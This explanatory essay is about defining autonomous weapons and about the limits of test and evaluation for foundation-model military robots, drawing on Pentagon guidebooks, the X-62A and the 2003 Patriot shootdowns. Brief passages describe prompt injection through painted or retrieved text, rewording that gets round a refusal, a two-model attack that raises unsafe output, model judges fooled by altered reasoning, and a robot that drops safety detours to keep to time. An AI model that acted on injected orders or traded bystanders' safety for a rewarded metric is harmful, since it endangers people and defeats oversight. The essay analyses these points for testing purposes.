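In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande propose a larger change. They would define an autonomous weapon system as any agent "capable of" selecting and engaging targets without further human intervention, including software that directs other machines. They worry that officials still look for autonomy in drones and missiles, while target selection is shifting to the software that commands them. Scout AI's Fury, which directs vehicles and drones, would clearly fall under their definition.

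Under the proposal, whether a robot counts as an autonomous weapon would also no longer depend on intention. If the armed robot can clear a building by itself, it is an autonomous weapon, even if the sergeant selects every target. Bondar and Mande add that the directive should cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill. Taken literally, that would include the unarmed robot that searches the school, which would close a gap, but it could also include a large share of military software. If the exemptions stayed the same, the senior officials would have far more reviews to do than under the 2023 text.

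A capability test is also hard to apply to generalist robots because nobody has a full list of what their models can do. A robot that refuses the order "clear the building" may obey the same order in other words, or after the next retraining. It would be more practical to classify an armed robot by what the whole machine permits, including its locks. If the trigger cannot move until an operator has confirmed a target, the robot is semi-autonomous whatever its model has learned, and testers can check the lock. Without such a lock, the robot would count as autonomous and go to the senior officials, regardless of what its owners intend.

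## How do military testers show that a system works within set limits?

Directive 3000.09 calls for realistic tests but leaves most of the method to the testers. Testers already have a method that works well for aircraft, guns and trucks. They pick a modest number of conditions from the operational envelope, run trials in a planned pattern and fit a statistical model to the results. Then they use the model to predict performance in untested conditions.

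The Pentagon's research and engineering office has published two handbooks on adapting this method to newer machines: the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) and the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025). The second covers machines that act in the physical world without continuous human control. Neither handbook is binding, but according to the autonomy guidebook, Pentagon regulations require testers to use "scientific test and analysis techniques", the department's name for planning trials and analysing their results statistically.

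### From a mission to a list of conditions

Testing starts from what users need to accomplish. Testers break a mission into tasks and write down where, when and with whom the machine must perform each one. One task of the hypothetical robot is to carry supplies along two kilometres of farm track from a depot to second squad. Testers could score a requirement to deliver up to 150 kilograms undamaged within 25 minutes without coming within two metres of a person, but not a requirement to "deliver promptly and safely".

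According to the Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook, how an autonomous machine does a task can matter to the mission, because the machine has to keep out of the way of allies and bystanders. A robot that reaches its destination on time has done only part of its job if it forced a soldier into a ditch on the way.

Testers then choose measures of success. They generally prefer a quantity such as minutes to a pass or fail, because deliveries in 14 and 24 minutes may both pass, but only the times show how close the second came to failing. A badly chosen measure can also make the system worse. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook gives the example of a chemical weapons detector whose developers are rewarded for catching attacks. Training then penalises missed attacks so heavily that false alarms multiply, possibly until troops can no longer use the detector. A robot maker paid only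 for punctual deliveries would have a similar incentive to let the robot pass people at speed. The test team would therefore record the delivery time, the robot's closest approach to a person, any damage to the load and each time a soldier had to help.

Testers next list the factors, meaning the conditions that might affect the result, and the levels of each factor that the trials will include. A first list for the supply run might look like this.

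| Factor | Level −1 | Level +1 | Why it might matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | Empty | 150 kg | A heavier robot climbs and brakes more slowly |
| Surface | Dry and firm | Wet mud | The tracks slip |
| Light | Day | Night | The cameras record less detail |
| Traffic | Empty track | People and vehicles | The robot has to stop or go round them |
| Radio | Clear | Jammed | The platoon cannot correct a mistake |

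Testers either hold other conditions steady or let them vary and record them. These might include the temperature, the height of the sun and the accent of the soldier giving the order. Deciding which conditions belong in the table takes engineering judgment. If the sun's height matters and nobody listed it, testers will mistake its effect for random scatter or attribute it to something else.

### A designed experiment

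Five factors with two levels each make 2⁵, or 32, combinations. A designed experiment is a plan for choosing among such combinations so that analysts can separate the effect of each factor from the effects of the others. The obvious alternative, changing one factor at a time, breaks down when factors interact. Suppose the robot takes these times to cover the two kilometres:

| | Dry track | Mud |
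|---|---|---|
| Empty | 14 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 150 kg | 16 minutes | 28 minutes |

Only a trial that combines load and mud reveals that the robot exceeds its 25-minute limit. An unloaded robot takes 14 minutes on a dry track, a load adds two minutes, and mud adds four. These figures add up to 20 minutes for a loaded robot in mud, but it actually takes 28 because the extra weight makes it sink.

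Analysts summarise such results in an equation. If x₁ is −1 for an empty robot and +1 for a full one, and x₂ is −1 for a dry track and +1 for mud, the time in minutes is

y = 19 + 3x₁ + 4x₂ + 2x₁x₂

The average time is 19 minutes. The 3 and the 4 are half the average change from loading the robot and from wetting the track, and the last term is the interaction. With all five factors, the equation becomes

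y = β₀ + Σ βᵢxᵢ + Σ βᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + ε

where the second sum runs over every pair of factors and ε is the scatter between repeated runs. It has one average, five single effects and ten interactions between pairs, which makes 16 unknown numbers. Sixteen well-chosen combinations can therefore supply them all, half of the full 32. A standard way to choose them is to set the radio according to the other four factors, x₅ = x₁x₂x₃x₄. A run with a full load (+1) in mud (+1) by day (−1) with people on the track (+1) then gets −1, a clear radio. Running each combination twice gives an estimate of the scatter.

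The saving depends on assuming that interactions among three or more factors are small, which is often reasonable for a truck. But suppose the robot's vision fails only at night, in mud, with people on the track. In this design, the product x₂x₃x₄ has the same value as x₁x₅ in every run, so part of that failure would appear in the equation as an interaction between load and radio jamming, and engineers might investigate the wrong fault.

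Testers also randomize the order of the runs where they can, so that a fading battery or a crew that improves with practice isn't mistaken for the effect of a factor under test. They can't always produce mud when they need it, so they may have to complete all the dry runs first and account for that in the analysis. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook also recommends sequential testing, in which early results determine later trials, and Bayesian statistics, in which analysts start with an estimate based on earlier knowledge and revise it as data come in. Both help when each live run is expensive.

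### Simulation, live trials and ordinary users

No test team can stage every interesting supply run with real people, vehicles and a jammer. The Department of Defense describes a trade-off between completeness and accuracy in its autonomy guidebook. Simulators can run a great many cases because they simplify the world, while the most accurate tests are slow, costly and few. It recommends alternating between simulation and the more accurate tests. Testers begin with one component, such as the detector and its camera, then test groups of components and finally the whole machine.

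At each stage, testers run a large batch of cheap simulated trials to find the conditions in which the machine always succeeds, always fails, or could do either. They then run live trials in the uncertain conditions, since a trial with a predictable result adds little. If the failures in 100,000 simulated deliveries occur mainly with heavy loads on muddy bends at night, they test the real robot in those conditions. When the live and simulated results differ, the usual cause is a flaw in the simulator, so engineers fix it and rerun the batch.

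Pentagon policy requires the checking of a simulator to end in accreditation, which is formal approval for a stated purpose. A simulator accredited for conventional software may need new accreditation for a neural network. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook explains that networks can respond to details of the input that people and ordinary programs ignore. A simulated puddle might look right to an engineer but lack the glare pattern that sends the robot off the track. The simulation should also run the robot's real software on the intended processors, because a substitute could hide important failures.

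According to a footnote in the same guidebook, statistical methods can validate a simulator against a small amount of live data, but not in regions that have no live data and where behaviour may be highly nonlinear, meaning out of proportion to the change in conditions. Live trials on muddy bends thus support the simulator's results for muddy bends, but anyone who relies on its results for snow without live runs in snow has to assume that it is about equally accurate there.

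Operational testing follows a readiness review, where officials examine earlier results, remaining risks and existing certifications. For a system with AI, they should expect questions about any emergent behaviour. The AI guidebook also relays the Pentagon's AI office's advice to judge the quality of training using typical troops rather than engineers, contractors or "golden" crews of hand-picked experts. An ordinary platoon may load the robot unevenly, mumble the order or send it out with a dirty lens. If the model predicts 23 minutes and the platoon's runs take 40, the testers have probably left a factor out of their table.

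### The premise behind a small number of tests

Suppose the platoon wants to send 75 kilograms through the mud, a load that no trial used. Setting x₁ to 0 and x₂ to +1 in the first equation gives 23 minutes, halfway between the times for an empty robot and a full one. This is interpolation, and it lets testers use a few trials to predict results for many conditions.

It is justified only if the time changes gradually with the load. Let f(w) be the time in mud with a load of w kilograms, and suppose engineers know from the motors and the robot's weight that one more kilogram can never change the time by more than six seconds, or 0.1 minutes. In symbols,

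|f(w) − f(v)| ≤ L · |w − v|, with L = 0.1

for any two loads w and v. The empty robot took 18 minutes, so with 75 kilograms it can take at most 18 + 7.5, or 25.5. The full robot took 28, so with 75 kilograms it must take at least 28 − 7.5, or 20.5. One more trial at 75 kilograms would leave every other load within 37.5 kilograms of a tested one, and the time for any load could then differ from the nearest measured time by at most 3.75 minutes. Without some value for L, the trials put no limit at all on what happens between them.

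The Pentagon's research and engineering office says on its web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that a system that can meet a very large number of situations can be tested comprehensively only if testers can describe its performance envelope, because they can then interpolate between test points and extrapolate beyond them. According to the office, machine learning makes this difficult because no underlying theory predicts how a trained model will behave. Small variations in the input often produce "chaotic changes", and continual retraining means that testers no longer have a fixed configuration to test.

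The Department of Defense's AI guidebook contrasts machine learning with physical machines. Testers can describe an aircraft's envelope by altitude, speed and weather, and its behaviour inside that envelope mostly changes gradually. They also know where to expect abrupt changes. An aircraft's performance can change sharply near Mach 1, the speed of sound, and radio conversation becomes much harder when the delay approaches 200 milliseconds, so testers add trials around those values. For most machine learning, no theory predicts where such changes will occur. Unacceptable performance may also appear in scattered patches throughout the envelope, where testers would not expect it.

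On the supply run, the limit of six seconds per kilogram still holds for the motors, but there is no such limit for the vision. The robot might keep to the track when the sun is 10 or 40 degrees above the horizon, but at 23 degrees mistake the glare on a puddle for the edge of the road. Trials at 10 and 40 degrees would give good, consistent results, and their small scatter would suggest that the prediction for 23 degrees was reliable. The AI guidebook warns that designed experiments tend to overestimate how predictable a learned system is, because the error between test points is estimated from the variation at the test points. Repeating a failed run may not reproduce the failure, since the clouds will have moved and the camera will not record exactly the same image.

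The office writes in its guidebook that comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components, but on its web page it writes only that such testing "has become challenging" and that traditional test design "may be insufficient". The milder wording is easier to defend because the argument rests on general properties of machine learning, and a particular network may behave quite smoothly over the conditions that matter for one job. Averages are also steadier than single decisions. The robot's monthly share of on-time deliveries may fall gradually as the nights lengthen, even if its reaction to any one puddle is erratic.

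The AI guidebook therefore separates average performance from worst-case performance. Traditional experiments may still measure the average, but for the worst case, testers need to search deliberately for "failure modes lurking between the design points". A logistics officer could use traditional experiments with some confidence to estimate how much water will reach the squads, but a safety officer could not use them to determine whether the robot will ever run over a sleeping soldier.

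### What the 2025 guidebooks recommend

Much of the advice in the Department of Defense's AI guidebook concerns the deliberate search for conditions in which a system performs badly. Trials may have to be more closely spaced and cover a wider range of conditions than in a conventional test plan. In adversarial testing, a computer uses the result of each trial to choose the next, moving towards conditions in which the system does worse. The available tools need an approved simulator, so the simulator's errors affect the search. Another technique, metamorphic testing, helps when testers can't specify the correct output but know how a change in the input should affect it. For example, "Take the water to second squad" and "Carry the water to second squad" should send the robot to the same place, and a tester can check thousands of such pairs without first deciding on the ideal route.

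The office also wants evidence about why a system succeeds. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook describes a vehicle that seems to recognise stop signs but actually stops for anything of a certain shade of red. It would pass all fifty of fifty trials with real stop signs. Testers could uncover the mistake by showing it a red jacket, or by using instruments that show which parts of the picture influenced its decision. According to the AI guidebook, it may be worth keeping such instruments on the system after fielding, despite their weight and power demands, because each retraining changes performance by an amount that generally can't be predicted.

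Mathematical proof would avoid sampling. Formal methods use logic to establish that a program has a stated property for every input in a given range, and the Department of Defense encourages their use. But these methods are still far from handling large models. In the AI guidebook's example, a tool called Neurify verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons, which is orders of magnitude smaller than a large language model. Proof may be more useful for the conventional software around the model, such as the trigger lock on the armed robot.

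The recommendations also say that testers should inspect the training data for gaps, join the programme while its requirements are still in draft, and make sure the contract gives the government access to data and models. Access would matter for the invented robot because its maker sells the same model commercially and might regard its training data as a trade secret. Without access, testers could still drive the robot, but they could not tell whether the training data included any muddy tracks at night.

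According to the autonomy guidebook, an autonomous system could face "billions to trillions of combinations" of conditions and scenarios. The guidebook's advice on testing is not entirely consistent. In one chapter, components without a predictive physical model require "comprehensive system-level testing", but in another, the number of possible interactions with the world effectively rules this out. The Department of Defense's approach is to combine evidence from simulation, mathematical analysis, live trials and monitoring during use into an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated purpose. The office does not claim that its methods guarantee success.

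Some of the examples in the autonomy guidebook concern missions that change after the test. The GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb, was meant for fixed targets such as buildings, but aircrews later worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it and could judge for themselves whether the new technique was working. An autonomous vehicle tested on American roads might likewise have to drive on the left in Britain, but it would have no operator at the controls, so testers must do much of the work of showing that it can adapt. The office also recommends applying the principles of Directive 3000.09 to autonomous systems that are not weapons. Programmes don't have to follow this advice, but those that do would put the unarmed robot that searches the school through similar testing.

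The Department of Defense's AI guidebook pays little attention to foundation models, and its main text does not use the term. It briefly introduces language models and other generative AI, describes testing them as "still in its infancy" and leaves the emerging issues to later editions. It does identify the central difficulty, which is that people often use these models for tasks the models were not explicitly trained to do, so testers may need to find out which other tasks a model can do reliably. But the chapter on performance measures covers older kinds of machine learning and omits generative models, even though an earlier page says that chapter will discuss them.

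The table of contents of the Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook lists no section on foundation models, language models or generative AI. The sections on black-box components and test coverage discuss machine learning only in general terms. A team testing the invented robot could use the guidebook's advice on dense sampling and adversarial search, but would have to devise its own measure of whether the robot had understood an order.

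Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. Unlike Directive 3000.09, it applies to AI across defence, armed or not, so it would cover the supply robot as well as the version with a machine gun. It requires teams to manage risks throughout a system's life and to follow the ministry's five ethical principles, one of which is reliability, and it makes named senior officers responsible for ensuring that they do. But JSP 936 is mainly about duties and accountability, and a British tester would still have to decide what to conclude about conditions that fall between those of two trials.

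### Learned pilots in the X-62A

The X-62A, an experimental fighter, shows how much the established approach can achieve with learned software when the task is narrow and the limits are firm. The aircraft is a modified F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. According to *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, developers in its Air Combat Evolution programme went from simulated dogfights to a real aircraft in less than three years. In December 2022 they loaded their AI agents, the programs that fly the aircraft, into the X-62A at Edwards Air Force Base in California and flew it several times over a few days.

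Within a year of that first installation, an agent had fought a practice dogfight against a human pilot. Edwards Air Force Base reports 21 test flights and over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software during that work. That averages nearly 5,000 lines per flight, a pace that would normally alarm the people responsible for airworthiness.

The aircraft's design made this possible. According to Calspan's *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight*, the experimental system works alongside the original flight control computer. A safety pilot is always aboard and can disengage the system, and the aircraft can also do so if it detects unsafe commands. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said these safeguards let the team update an agent with flight data and fly it again within hours. The official also called live flights critical for checking how far the real aircraft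 differed from the simulator. The autonomy guidebook recommends the same cycle of simulation and live trials.

The X-62A flights are good evidence that fixed limits let engineers test changing, learned software on a dangerous machine, but much weaker evidence of how well any one agent flies. The software kept changing over the 21 flights, so an analyst could not simply pool them to estimate how often the final version would make a serious mistake. The team also had a safety pilot, and an infantry platoon's robot would not have one.

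The task was also narrower, because a dogfight has a recognisable goal and decades of flying have shown what an F-16 can safely do. The early work concentrated on manoeuvring. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed* describes later sensor upgrades that will let researchers examine how algorithms combine data from several operational sensors. For the supply robot, interpreting the scene is the larger part of the problem from the start.

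### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Testers of foundation-model robots should expect failures like those of the Patriot air defence system, although Patriot contained no foundation model. It tracked objects by radar and classified them by written rules that used features such as speed and flight path. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the system misclassified two friendly aircraft as enemy missiles. American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three aviators.

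A British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the rules for recognising anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, were very broad because they had to cover the many types in use worldwide. The descending Tornado fitted these rules, and the equipment that should have identified it as friendly was probably not working. The battery had no link to the wider network, which might have corrected the mistake. Its crew believed they were under attack and had little time to decide whether to fire.

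The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the 2003 Iraq war in a report released in 2005. It found that the system had done well against missiles, but that its largely automatic operation was suited to a heavy missile attack, which the war did not involve. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile. Each flight could pass several batteries, so the board put the number of opportunities for a mistake in the millions. With that many opportunities, even a one-in-a-million error becomes likely.

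The number of friendly aircraft per enemy missile was a factor in the experimental-design sense, and in the war it was far from the level Patriot's designers and crews had prepared for. Good results against missiles could not show how the system would treat many friendly aircraft. Better test coverage would not have fully solved the problem, because nobody had acted adequately on some of the evidence available before the war. The board also found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft performed poorly, and that training exercises had already revealed this.

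Investigators could read the written rules that misclassified a Tornado jet as a missile, and engineers could narrow them, but the hypothetical robot's neural network has no such rules to correct.

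## Can a robot be verified when its tasks are not specified in advance?

Engineers could narrow Patriot's rules because they knew what the rules were for: picking out enemy missiles and leaving friendly aircraft alone. For most of the orders that a platoon could give the hypothetical robot, nobody has written down what would count as carrying them out correctly. Critics of current practice consider this a deeper problem than any shortage of trials. Their argument has three steps:

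1. Verifying a behaviour means comparing it with a specification.
2. A generalist robot has no specification for most of what it can do.
3. Therefore nobody can verify most of what it does.

More trials would not remove the difficulty. Suppose platoons order the robot to search buildings 10,000 times, and every run is recorded. If nobody has decided whether the robot should force open a locked cupboard, testers can count how often it did so but not how often it was right. They would still lack what software engineers call a "test oracle", a means of telling right behaviour from wrong.

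### How far the argument reaches

The first step is true by definition, but a specification doesn't have to list every behaviour. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase et al., 2026) points out that established test methods never needed such a list, only a range of behaviour that testers can bound well enough for a sample to represent the whole. For example, "Deliver any load up to 150 kilograms to any squad within two kilometres, undamaged and within 25 minutes" covers an enormous number of orders in one sentence.

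In symbols, let ℓ be the order, e the surroundings and τ everything the robot does from hearing the order to finishing. A specification is then a rule

S(ℓ, e, τ) = 1 if the robot's conduct is acceptable, and 0 if it is not

Engineers can write S once for a robot that only hauls supplies, because ℓ varies only in load and destination. If the robot takes any order, they would need a version of S for every kind of order, including kinds nobody has thought of.

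Some rules apply whatever the order, so they have the simpler form G(e, τ), without ℓ. Examples are "never leave the walled yard" and "never fire before an operator has confirmed the target". Testers can check such rules even under orders that nobody foresaw, so a robot without a full specification is still partly verifiable. But few useful rules are this general. "Never come within two metres of a person" would stop the robot from picking up a casualty. If engineers add an exception for casualties, they have to say which orders and people it covers, which means specifying tasks again. A robot that never moves would also satisfy most of these general rules.

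The second step depends on what "most" means. Nearly all the orders that English allows have no specification, but the platoon will only ever give a tiny fraction of them. Suppose a dozen written patterns, such as "carry this load to that place", cover 95 per cent of the orders it does give. At 200 orders a month, ten would fall outside the patterns. Testers could cover the other 190 by verifying the robot's conduct on the dozen patterns in the ordinary way, but they could check its conduct on the ten only against the general rules. The argument therefore rules out a certificate for "any order", but not one that covers much of the robot's everyday work.

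### The Pentagon's "Reliable" principle

The Pentagon accepted a version of this reasoning in February 2020, when it adopted five ethical principles for AI. According to the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, the principle named "Reliable" requires AI capabilities to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and to be tested for safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout their lives. The principles apply to both combat and non-combat functions, so unlike Directive 3000.09, they cover the unarmed robot that searches the school.

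The Defense Innovation Board, the Pentagon's panel of outside technology advisers, wrote an earlier draft of the principle. Its *DIB AI Principles supporting document* called for an "explicit, well-defined domain of use". "Domain" suggests an operational envelope that includes places and conditions as well as jobs, while a list of jobs alone could satisfy "uses". The change may have been only editorial. Under either wording, "carry up to 150 kilograms on unpaved roads" would be specific enough, but "assist the platoon as ordered" would not. A robot with many other abilities could still have defined uses, which is what the principle calls for.

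The principle's standing in 2026 is uncertain. The Department of War (2026) issued a new AI strategy on 9 January, and Defense One (2026) reports that its section on "Responsible AI" is subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The Pentagon's website now keeps the 2020 announcement in a historical collection, with a warning that some contents may be outdated. Neither fact amounts to a repeal, and the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 still requires senior reviewers to verify that an autonomous weapon follows the AI ethics principles. The principle therefore has more force for the armed robot than for the one that carries water.

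The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reports that the White House memorandum of June 2026 separately orders "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" of national security AI. The memorandum also provides for standard test methods and a dedicated test range, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. A range is useful only once somebody has decided what a robot must do on it. In November 2025, however, the Pentagon dissolved its central process for setting requirements, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms* calls "arduous". The services can still write requirements, and may do so faster, but somebody has to do more of that work for a generalist robot than before.

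### Earlier warnings and proposals for reform

Porter, McAnally and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that advises the Pentagon, described much of the problem before robots ran on foundation models. Their *Trustworthy Autonomy* (2020) held that AI leaves the basic steps of testing unchanged but weakens the standard techniques for carrying them out. Open-ended orders make even the first step, identifying the tasks, difficult, and the outcomes, conditions and test points all depend on those tasks.

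Tate (2019), a colleague at the same institute, argued in *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems* that normal testing could not cover every decision an autonomous system might face, so testers should measure its "thinking" as well as its performance. If a vehicle hits a tree, they should be able to tell whether it failed to see the tree, did not recognise it, did not understand that trees are solid, planned a bad path, or hit the tree to avoid something worse. A system that consistently acts for the right reasons deserves some trust in situations that nobody tested.

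This idea suits a classical autonomy stack, where testers can read what passes from the detector to the planner. It is harder to apply to a vision-language-action model, which may have no identifiable point at which "tree" becomes "obstacle". Porter and colleagues recommended modular designs partly for this reason, and warned that black boxes prevent testers from drawing conclusions about untested scenarios. Builders who train a single network to turn camera images into movements have done the opposite. Some models also write out their reasoning, but before relying on it, testers would have to establish that it determines the movements.

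A National Academies committee found the Air Force's testing of AI largely ad hoc. Its report, *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), names "understanding what requirements to test against" as a fundamental and persistent challenge. The committee's reasons were that AI systems give probabilistic results and can change as they take in new data. Open-ended tasks add a third reason. The committee still considered the basic principles of systems engineering "equally applicable to AI" and recommended starting from them.

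The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also wants to reform the existing system rather than replace it. In CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), Josh Wallin recommends that policy offices and engineers turn broad principles into measures that testers can assess. He wants programmes to identify difficult systems by their characteristics instead of relying on definitions of AI or on self-reporting. Porter and colleagues provide evidence that self-reporting is unreliable. When the Pentagon's AI centre asked programmes whether they involved AI, none replied, though the centre itself had counted several hundred that did. Wallin also recommends shared simulation tools, contracts that disclose which parts of a system use AI, and safety rules for test ranges that account for the lower risk to life when nobody is on board.

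Wallin's most useful recommendation for a generalist robot is that developers, testers and operators keep revising the measures together from an early stage. A platoon could use a prototype for a month while testers logged every order. The testers would probably find a few common kinds of order and some surprises, such as requests to hold a door or light a stairwell. They could write pass marks for the common kinds, then repeat the exercise. This would shrink the unspecified part of the robot's work but not eliminate it, because soldiers will keep finding other uses for a robot that accepts new tasks.

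### General evaluations and general training

Developers of foundation models often cite scores on general benchmarks and the results of red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful output, in support of their models. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that neither is test and evaluation as engineers of safety-critical systems understand it. For those engineers, a safety claim has to specify an application, its surroundings and the risk people will accept. Aviation regulators, for example, approve a particular aircraft design against airworthiness requirements, and there is no standard assessment for "generic" vehicles.

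The two researchers, both at the AI Now Institute, illustrate acceptable risk with Safety Integrity Levels, an engineering scale for how often a protective function may fail when it is needed. At the lowest level, it may fail 1 to 10 per cent of the time, and at the highest, 0.001 to 0.01 per cent. Engineers could set such a level for the invented robot's trigger lock because everyone knows what the lock has to do, but to set one for "obeys orders sensibly", somebody would first have to define what counts as a failure.

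Khlaaf and Myers West also object to companies deciding how much risk is acceptable. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, who held that in a democracy technologists should calculate risks and leave the decision to others. Directive 3000.09 gives that decision to officials but sets no numerical limit, so a maker's own benchmark could easily become the standard by default. The January 2026 strategy, as quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, shows how a model's score can gain an official role, since it orders benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a primary criterion for procurement. A platoon could not use such a score to predict whether a robot will stop for a child, though a high one might be some evidence about a chatbot's answers.

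General tests are still useful for ruling models out. If a model confuses crutches with rifles in ordinary photographs, testers can reject it for armed work without a field trial. Red-teaming can also produce proper engineering evidence if testers aim it at a stated hazard, such as the robot reporting an occupied school as empty. Khlaaf and Myers West themselves name boundary testing and stress testing as the recognised equivalents. Their objection is strong against treating a general result as proof that a model is fit for a particular job, but much weaker against using that result as a first filter.

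They also claim that training models for general tasks, instead of exclusively military ones, "only expands the failure modes". For example, if an enemy paints "Leave all supplies here" on a wall, a robot whose model has learned to read might treat it as an order, while a single-purpose hauler that can't read would ignore it. Richard and colleagues describe the software version of this attack, in which a model retrieves a document and mistakes text inside it for a command.

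But broad training can also remove failures. A model that has seen thousands of photographs of crutches may be less likely to mistake one for a rifle than a model trained only on military pictures. Khlaaf and Myers West do not measure whether broad training adds more failures than it removes, and the answer could differ from job to job. A robot could have more ways to fail and still fail less often. The platoon would benefit, but testers would have more kinds of failure to look for and less idea of where to look.

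### Which claims can testers still support?

Richard and colleagues have made the most detailed attempt to say what testing can still establish. They studied the use of "agentic" AI in command and control, the work of directing military forces. Agentic AI pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own information and tools. They screened 26 documents, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, extracted 240 test practices and interviewed about a dozen specialists. They then identified eight assumptions that these practices make about the system under test. The right-hand column below applies them to the invented robot.

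| What testers assume | How the robot could break the assumption |
|---|---|
| They can sort behaviour into classes and sample each one | "Clear the doorway" may mean moving a chair or removing the squad's barricade |
| They can specify the inputs | The robot decides where to point its cameras, and so what it sees |
| The connected equipment is known before fielding | A neighbouring unit's drone starts sharing its map |
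| Repeated trials sample one stable process | One wrong turn changes everything the robot meets afterwards |
| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | The robot remembers last week's patrols and acts differently with the same weights |
| The objective stays fixed | Under pressure to be punctual, the robot stops making detours around people |
| Tests of the parts predict the whole | The robot and the drone each work alone but misread each other's messages |
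| A person can understand and stop the system | One soldier has to watch five robots |

The paper concerns headquarters software, so how far it applies to a robot depends on the robot's design. A robot that keeps no memory between errands cannot be affected by last week's patrols, and one that exchanges no messages with other machines avoids the map-sharing problem. A buyer can therefore make some of the assumptions true again by giving up features. The assumption in the first row is the hardest to restore this way, because the robot's main purpose is to take open-ended orders.

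Combining approved parts can create risks that testing each part alone would miss. In one experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker obtained unsafe output 43 per cent of the time by using two models together, but less than 3 per cent of the time by using either model alone. The experiment involved a deliberate attack on language models, so the figures don't measure how often robots fail. But testers still have reason to examine the whole of an arrangement like Scout AI's Fury, where one large model delegates to smaller ones.

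Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record can't support broad claims about how an agentic system will behave, but that narrower claims could be supported if the methods for establishing them mature. One such claim is that the system is dependable in a stated role and context. They borrow this approach from self-driving cars, whose makers test against a declared operational design domain, and they concede that roads and weather are easier to specify than a battlefield with an enemy on it. Other claims concern hard limits that software enforces during use, and how much behaviour varies when testers repeat a task with the same model, settings and starting memory.

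A further claim concerns the whole course of action instead of the final result. Suppose the robot reports that the school is empty, and it is. The report is correct, but if the robot never looked into the back room, it was correct by luck. Testers can write a rule that catches this without prescribing a route:

t(r) < T for every room r on the ground floor

where t(r) is the time at which the robot finished looking into room r, and T is the time of its report. The rule is a partial specification for searching. It works in any building whose rooms the testers can list, though it doesn't say whether the robot recognised what it saw or whether it should have forced the cupboard.

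Some developers use another language model to judge conduct that no such rule can capture. Richard and colleagues recommend this for exploring and sorting results but not for certification. In the first benchmark of such judges with expert annotations, none performed well on all types of task. Another study found that changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions could raise the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. A panel of experienced sergeants would be harder to fool in this way, but it would be slower and its members might disagree.

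Richard and colleagues mostly inferred the weaknesses in the eight assumptions from how the methods and systems work. They ran no experiments, and they acknowledge that classified programmes or informal practice may already fill some of the gaps. Their paper gives good reason to doubt a broad certificate for a generalist robot, but it does not measure how badly a decision based on ordinary tests would turn out.

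### Approving the use instead of the model

One reply to the whole argument is that officials don't need to certify the model, because they can approve the robot only for a specific use, such as carrying supplies on farm tracks. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (Tate, 2021) defines assurance in this way, as enough justified confidence for the authorities to permit a system's employment "in specified contexts". Khlaaf and Myers West could accept much of this, since they too insist on evidence for a particular application. The remaining disagreement is about how broad a "use" can be before the evidence for it becomes too weak.

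Tate recalls that early civil engineers often found it easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it could carry. A posted weight limit lets people use a bridge without knowing its full strength, and approving a model only for certain uses works similarly. The weight limit is easier to enforce, however, because a guard can weigh a lorry, while a forbidden order may look like a permitted one. For example, "Take this crate to the school" usually describes an ordinary delivery, but the order would be forbidden if the crate contained explosives and families were sheltering in the school.

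The limit also depends on the soldiers. Tate calls a system trustworthy only if the people it works with will dependably employ it correctly. He cites AI systems for reading scans, which helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments. In clinical practice they raised costs without improving detection, and some patients had worse outcomes. A platoon that keeps to the approved list during a two-week test may not do so in its third month at the front. Operational testers would have to examine how often tired soldiers give orders outside the list and what the robot then does. They can test this because "refuse or ask when an order is not on the list" is itself a specification.

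Approval by use is the best answer to the specification argument, but it requires giving up the general certificate. The platoon would have a robot approved for perhaps three jobs, though its model can attempt thousands. Testers could add jobs to the list as they finish testing them. How much testing each new job needs depends on whether evidence from hauling water also counts towards hauling ammunition or evacuating casualties, and testers can't determine that from a list of uses alone.

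### Are soldiers certified any differently?

Armies already give soldiers open-ended orders without first testing them on every possible task. A recruit passes a rifle test, a driving test and a series of exercises, and a sergeant then tells her to search a school. Nobody has written pass marks for every order she might receive, and nobody can inspect her brain to predict her decisions. Anyone who refuses to certify a robot from tests on a sample of its possible tasks has to explain why such tests are enough for a soldier.

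The comparison does show that responsible use doesn't require a complete specification. Soldiers work under general rules, such as the rules of engagement, and learn specific tasks to fixed standards. Their qualifications also limit what they may do, much like an approved list of uses. Tate's 2019 paper notes that a car licence doesn't entitle its holder to ride a motorcycle or drive a large lorry.

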